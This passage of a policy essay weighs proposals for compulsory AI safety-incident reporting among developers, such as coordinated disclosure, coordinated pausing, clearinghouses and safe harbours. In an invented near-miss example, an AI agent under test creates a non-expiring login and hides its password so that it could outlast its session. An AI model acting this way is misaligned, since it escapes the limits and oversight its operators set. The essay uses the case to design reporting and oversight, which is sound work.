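Smaller developers and their investors often argue that safety rules entrench the companies that are already ahead. Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI startups, wrote in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that some company heads stood to profit from regulation that would shield them from startups and open-source competitors. He also stands to profit if startups escape regulation, but he may still be right that leading companies can afford compliance more easily.

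A duty that falls mainly on the leading developers would answer much of this objection. They would pay most of the cost, and newcomers would receive knowledge they could not afford to produce. Such a duty would be much fairer to newcomers than the antitrust exemption in the Schiff-Banks bill, which guarantees them no benefit.

But rules about who can receive safety information can bring the problem back. If a company had to pass an expensive audit before it could see any of it, the leaders would exchange lessons that many startups couldn't get. Customers might then prefer the leaders' models because they were safer. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by paying for small developers' audits and by making ordinary lessons available without an audit.

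A threshold can also discourage growth. A developer with $490 million in revenue might delay a product to stay below California's threshold, although the extra duties would probably cost far less than the lost sales. Developers close to a computing threshold can avoid the duties more easily, by distilling a stronger model or training a slightly smaller one. A duty that increased gradually would weaken both incentives, but it would be harder to write and enforce.

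## Proposals for a compulsory exchange among developers

Researchers have proposed at least four ways to get safety findings from one AI developer to the others, and all four could operate under a law. The proposals differ on what should trigger a warning and whether its recipients must act on it. Experience in other industries supports compulsory reports, an independent body to draw lessons from them, and legal protection for honest reporting. Near misses are the hardest events to cover because developers can easily hide them, so a law that covered them would need inspectors who could read developers' logs. A safe harbour should protect what a company tells the clearinghouse, but people harmed by an AI system should keep their right to sue.

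### Four designs

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) applies the software industry's custom of private warnings to AI abilities that could seriously threaten public safety, such as helping to design pathogens. Congress would appoint a coordinator within the US government, and whoever found such an ability would send the coordinator the evidence. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", mainly government agencies but also AI companies and the firms that supply computing power.

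In one of the paper's scenarios, a developer discovers before release that its model is good at cyberattacks. Early notice lets the government and AI developers use the same ability to protect critical infrastructure. The design suits dangerous abilities better than accidents. For example, the coordinator might never hear about a model that filed visa applications on the wrong website, because doing so takes no dangerous ability.

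*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposes that developers share warnings about dangerous models and pause work in response. When a model fails a set of dangerous-capability evaluations, its developer would stop training and releasing it, restrict access to similar models already in use, and hold back related research. Other developers would receive a notice and pause work on their own similar models. They would all resume once they understood the capability and had adequate safeguards. The paper describes four versions, from a purely voluntary pause to a law that requires both the evaluations and the pause.

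The notice could come from the developer, a public announcement or a third party, such as an auditor that tests several companies' models under contracts that let it warn them all. Using such an auditor would also ease some of the antitrust problems with a joint pause.

A shared pause makes it easier to admit a failed test, because the developer doesn't fall behind while it fixes the problem. But every other developer has a reason to argue that its own models are not "similar", and the paper doesn't define that term or the danger threshold. A law could require the notice without the pause. A developer that received an unnecessary warning would then spend a few hours checking instead of losing months of work.

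*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) divides information by who should see it. Only the government would learn how a developer trains its models and what it is training next. The government, other developers and independent experts would all receive test results, accounts of incidents and near misses, and descriptions of safeguards. A developer would get this information from others only if it contributed its own.

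The paper acknowledges that these categories overlap. In its biosecurity appendix, only the government sees how good a model is at biology in general, but competitors see whether it can explain how to make a pandemic pathogen. A competitor could infer much of the model's general ability from the pathogen results, which are also more dangerous if they leak. Somebody would have to edit such results before developers exchanged them.

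Kolt and colleagues suggest that developers in a voluntary exchange pay a deposit and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith. A company that paid $50 million and got back $10 million a year would have a reason to stay for five years. But it could still report nothing and say it had no incidents.

GovAI's brief, published two months after the Hugging Face breach, makes recommendations that address several weaknesses the breach exposed. Developers would have to preserve specified data and report near misses, including those in training, testing and internal use. Independent investigators would examine serious cases. GovAI also wants more reliable ways to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face when it stopped an intruder it could not identify. Developers would have to plan repairs, and the authorities would check that developers carried them out and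 that the lessons reached the rest of the industry.

| Proposal | What triggers a report | What competitors receive | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| O’Brien and colleagues | Evidence of a dangerous ability | Whatever the coordinator passes on | Mainly government agencies |
| Alaga and Schuett | A failed evaluation | Notice of the failure | Every developer with a similar model |
| Kolt and colleagues | New information about risks, incidents or safeguards | Most of it, if they contribute | Each recipient decides |
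| GovAI | An incident or near miss | The lessons | The developer that had the failure |

GovAI's plan is the best basis for a duty to share, because it covers an event from the first report to the repair. It would be stronger if developers that received a lesson also had to show they had acted on it.

### What nine other industries chose

Wei and Heim compared incident reporting in nine American industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They found that few systems both help people learn from incidents and hold companies responsible, because people are less willing to report an incident when they expect the report to lead to a fine. A government that wants both learning and accountability may need two separate systems.

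Compulsory reporting generally covers events that caused serious harm, and there is some evidence that it works. Wei and Heim cite a study which found that complaints about identity theft fell by 10.1% on average in American states that made companies report data breaches to the attorney general. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

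People usually report near misses through voluntary systems. The most admired is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator, lets NASA run. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system has received more than 2 million reports since 1975. NASA also runs a similar scheme for railways, but only 23 of 800 companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective.

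AI may turn out more like rail than aviation. Wei and Heim note that developers compete hard and have been reluctant to share technical details. The industry also has almost no unions, which help run some of aviation's other reporting programmes, so copying aviation's protections would not guarantee that developers took part. This is a good reason to make reports of near misses compulsory, while punishing only developers that hide them.

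NASA's success also suggests that a regulator should not run the clearinghouse. But a body without legal powers cannot punish concealment, so a separate authority should be able to fine developers that fail to report, lie or destroy evidence.

It is less clear who could act as the clearinghouse in the United States. Kolt and colleagues say that a government recipient needs good security, technical skill, the ability to respond and independence. The Commerce Department's AI centre has relevant expertise, but PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that its staff have been answering informally to a White House office, which has raised concerns about its independence. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an exchange, but its members are the companies that a clearinghouse would have to investigate. A new body with its own budget, whose head the president could not easily dismiss, would be safer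 but would take longer to set up.

Employees who report often fear retaliation, so many reporting systems hide their names. When companies report under a legal duty, the authority usually knows who they are and may need to ask them questions. An AI clearinghouse could likewise know which developer reported an event but leave the developer's name out of the bulletin. This would give only limited protection, because the industry is so small that competitors might guess the company from the kind of test involved.

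Companies also need to know where to report. According to Wei and Heim, 22 federal agencies have at least 45 requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents, some of them overlapping. AI incident reporting could become similarly fragmented. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers 72 hours to report, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. A rival bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would give them seven days and require the Commerce Department to tell congressional leaders about the worst cases within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. Whatever deadline Congress chooses, one office could receive every report and forward it to the clearinghouse, much as the US Coast Guard's response centre routes reports of spills and railway accidents to the right agency.

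### One near miss from notice to repair

An invented example shows what a clearinghouse would do. A developer is testing an AI agent overnight on rented computers, and the agent's login expires at 6 a.m., when the test ends. At 2 a.m. the agent creates a second login with no expiry date, which its permissions allow, and saves the password in a file. An engineer notices and deletes the login at 5 a.m. The agent has harmed nobody and crossed no limit, but if the second login had still existed at 6 a.m., the agent could have kept working after the test was supposed to end.

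Within a day, the developer sends the clearinghouse half a page describing what the agent did and whether other companies' agents might do the same. It does not have to explain the cause yet. The Frontier Model Forum warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they require analysis a company has not finished. Wei and Heim suggest that a short first notice, with details to follow, may suit serious AI incidents, and the same approach would work here.

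The developer also locks copies of the agent's logs, its permissions and the staff's messages about the event, so that neither the agent nor an employee can change them. The clearinghouse's investigators read these records at the developer's offices over the next week. They find that the agent created a spare login in 3 of 40 similar tests, and that the engineer had happened to see only one of the three. The computers let any login create another, and the agent's training had rewarded it for finishing long tasks.

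On day 10 the clearinghouse drafts a bulletin that leaves out the names of the company and the model. The bulletin mentions that the agent had learned to be persistent, but doesn't explain how it learned this. The clearinghouse also removes the commands the agent used to hide the password, because an attacker could copy them. The developer has two days to propose further cuts and must justify each one, as drug companies do in Europe.

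The bulletin reaches other developers and testing firms on day 14. It tells them to search their records for logins that agents have created, and to cancel every login when a test ends. By day 30, each recipient must report what it found and changed, and show that an agent in a new test could not keep its access. One recipient finds that one of its own agents used a spare login for a week last spring. It must now report this as an incident, and the clearinghouse learns that the problem is more serious than it had thought.

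### Where delay and concealment can enter

| Stage | What could go wrong | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| First notice | Nobody reads the logs, or a manager decides that the login was harmless | Weekly log reviews, and a deadline that starts when any employee notices |
| Preserving logs | The system deletes them after a few days | A minimum storage period for all tests |
| Investigation | The developer hands over only the test the engineer saw | Access to every similar test |
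| Removing secrets | The developer calls the cause of the event a trade secret | A short legal list of what may stay secret |
| Bulletin | The clearinghouse waits until it understands everything | A provisional warning within three days |
| Proof of action | A recipient says it has fixed the problem without checking | Auditors who repeat the test |

The worst failure is silence at the start, because without a first notice none of the later steps happens. Suppose the engineer deletes the login and tells nobody. If auditors later read the logs of 10 of the 40 tests, chosen at random, their chance of seeing at least one of the three spare logins is:

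1 − (30 × 29 × 28) ÷ (40 × 39 × 38) = 59%

In the earlier example of five developers, a company that disclosed a flaw ended up 3 units worse off. With a 59% chance of discovery, it would do better to disclose if it would lose more than about 5 units by being caught (3 ÷ 0.59). With only a 5% chance, that loss would have to exceed 60 units. Regular inspections would therefore let a law work with fairly modest fines.

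Reports from people other than the developer can reveal incidents it doesn't report. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the Federal Aviation Administration learns of about 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Most reports come through one system, but at least ten others contribute. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, similarly recommends compulsory, voluntary and public reporting channels for AI incidents, along with an independent agency to investigate significant ones. With several channels, an engineer could report an incident directly to the clearinghouse even if their manager had decided not to.

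### Would useful warnings get lost?

The Frontier Model Forum's worry about volume has some basis. Wei and Heim cite an estimate from healthcare that near misses can be 300 times as common as events that cause harm. If AI developers had 20 harmful incidents a year, they might have 6,000 near misses. A clearinghouse that spent a day on each would need about 27 employees working 220 days a year. But if it spent 15 minutes on a first reading of each, the readings would take 1,500 hours, less than one person's working year, and investigators could concentrate on the few that mattered. By comparison, the aviation system has received more than 40,000 reports a year on average.

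AI agents could produce far more reports than pilots do, because a developer may run the same test thousands of times. The law should let a developer report each kind of event once, with a count of how often it happened.

A compulsory exchange should also list the events it covers. Many of the experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous abilities were too vague. Vagueness can lead companies to report too much, because they fear punishment for leaving something out, or too little, because they fear a report will fall outside the legal protections. Wei and Heim describe how American carmakers took advantage of unclear rules on safety defects. One denied that a problem was a safety matter and later recalled cars because of it. A specific description such as "an agent obtained access that would outlast its task" leaves much less room for argument than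 "a significant safety concern".

### Would a duty damage the voluntary exchange?

The Forum also worries that candid conversations will create duties to report. A law can address this by making the event itself trigger the duty. The developer in the example would have to report the spare login whether or not it had told a competitor, so keeping quiet in the Forum's exchange would not help it avoid reporting. A company that only heard about the login from a competitor would have no duty to report it.

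Some voluntary sharing might still stop, because lawyers would probably want to approve every message about an event under investigation. Nobody can estimate this loss without figures on members' contributions. Aviation has the most successful voluntary system, and airlines must also report certain accidents, so voluntary and compulsory reporting can coexist. Developers would also still use the voluntary exchange for some work that the compulsory one would not cover, such as comparing early ideas about new attacks before any incident has occurred.

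### Would a central store attract thieves?

The most serious practical objection is that a database of every developer's failures would be valuable to criminals and foreign intelligence services. If they stole it, they could use warnings meant for developers to plan attacks.

The best protection is to collect less. In the example, the full logs never leave the developer, so a thief who broke into the clearinghouse would find only short notices, investigators' notes and bulletins that were already free of dangerous detail. The clearinghouse could delete the most sensitive notes once developers had fixed the problem. Kolt and colleagues suggest that specialised agencies might receive reports in their own fields, such as a biosecurity agency for reports about biological weapons. Splitting up the reports makes patterns across them harder to notice, but that is an acceptable drawback for the few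 that would directly help an attacker.

### What a safe harbour should protect

Fear of legal trouble is among the most common reasons that people and companies give for not reporting, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that fear legal trouble may also write less down, and a duty to report does little good if engineers discuss failures only by phone.

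A safe harbour should stop regulators and plaintiffs from using a report as evidence against the company that filed it. The company should not be fined for a near miss that it reported on time, or be liable to customers or business partners for disclosing what the law required. Employees who report in good faith should be protected from dismissal.

The safe harbour should not extend to the facts behind the report. Suppose an AI agent deletes a clinic's appointment records, and the developer admits in its report to the clearinghouse that two engineers had worried about the agent's permissions. If the clinic sues, it should not be able to use the report, but it should be able to obtain the agent's logs and the engineers' original emails, and question the engineers under oath. If the safe harbour covered the emails too, a developer could keep any damaging document out of court by attaching it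 to a report.

The clinic would still lose something, since the report might have explained in a page what its lawyers now have to work out from thousands of messages. The law could reduce this loss by requiring the developer to tell anyone harmed by its AI system what happened and when.

A company should lose its protection if it reports late without good reason, lies, destroys logs or fails to make the repairs it promised. Reckless conduct should remain punishable even if the company reports it promptly. Otherwise, a company could take any risk and escape punishment by reporting it afterwards. If a company ignores a bulletin and the same failure later hurts someone, the company should not be able to keep the bulletin out of court.

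A safe harbour also has to last. Eastland's *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026) reports that the Trump administration embraced legal liability in October 2026 as a way to enforce AI safety. A month later, its task force advised agencies to ease liability, according to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026). A company deciding whether to admit a failure cannot rely on a policy that changes so quickly, especially as lawsuits can follow years later. A statute would be more dependable, and Congress has a model in cybersecurity. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports that a draft AI bill from June would extend legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks.

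Nobody knows how much protection AI developers need before they will report candidly, so GovAI's suggestion of a pilot is sensible. A government could protect reports of near misses for two years, have auditors check a random sample of logs for events developers left out, and narrow the protection if it made no difference.
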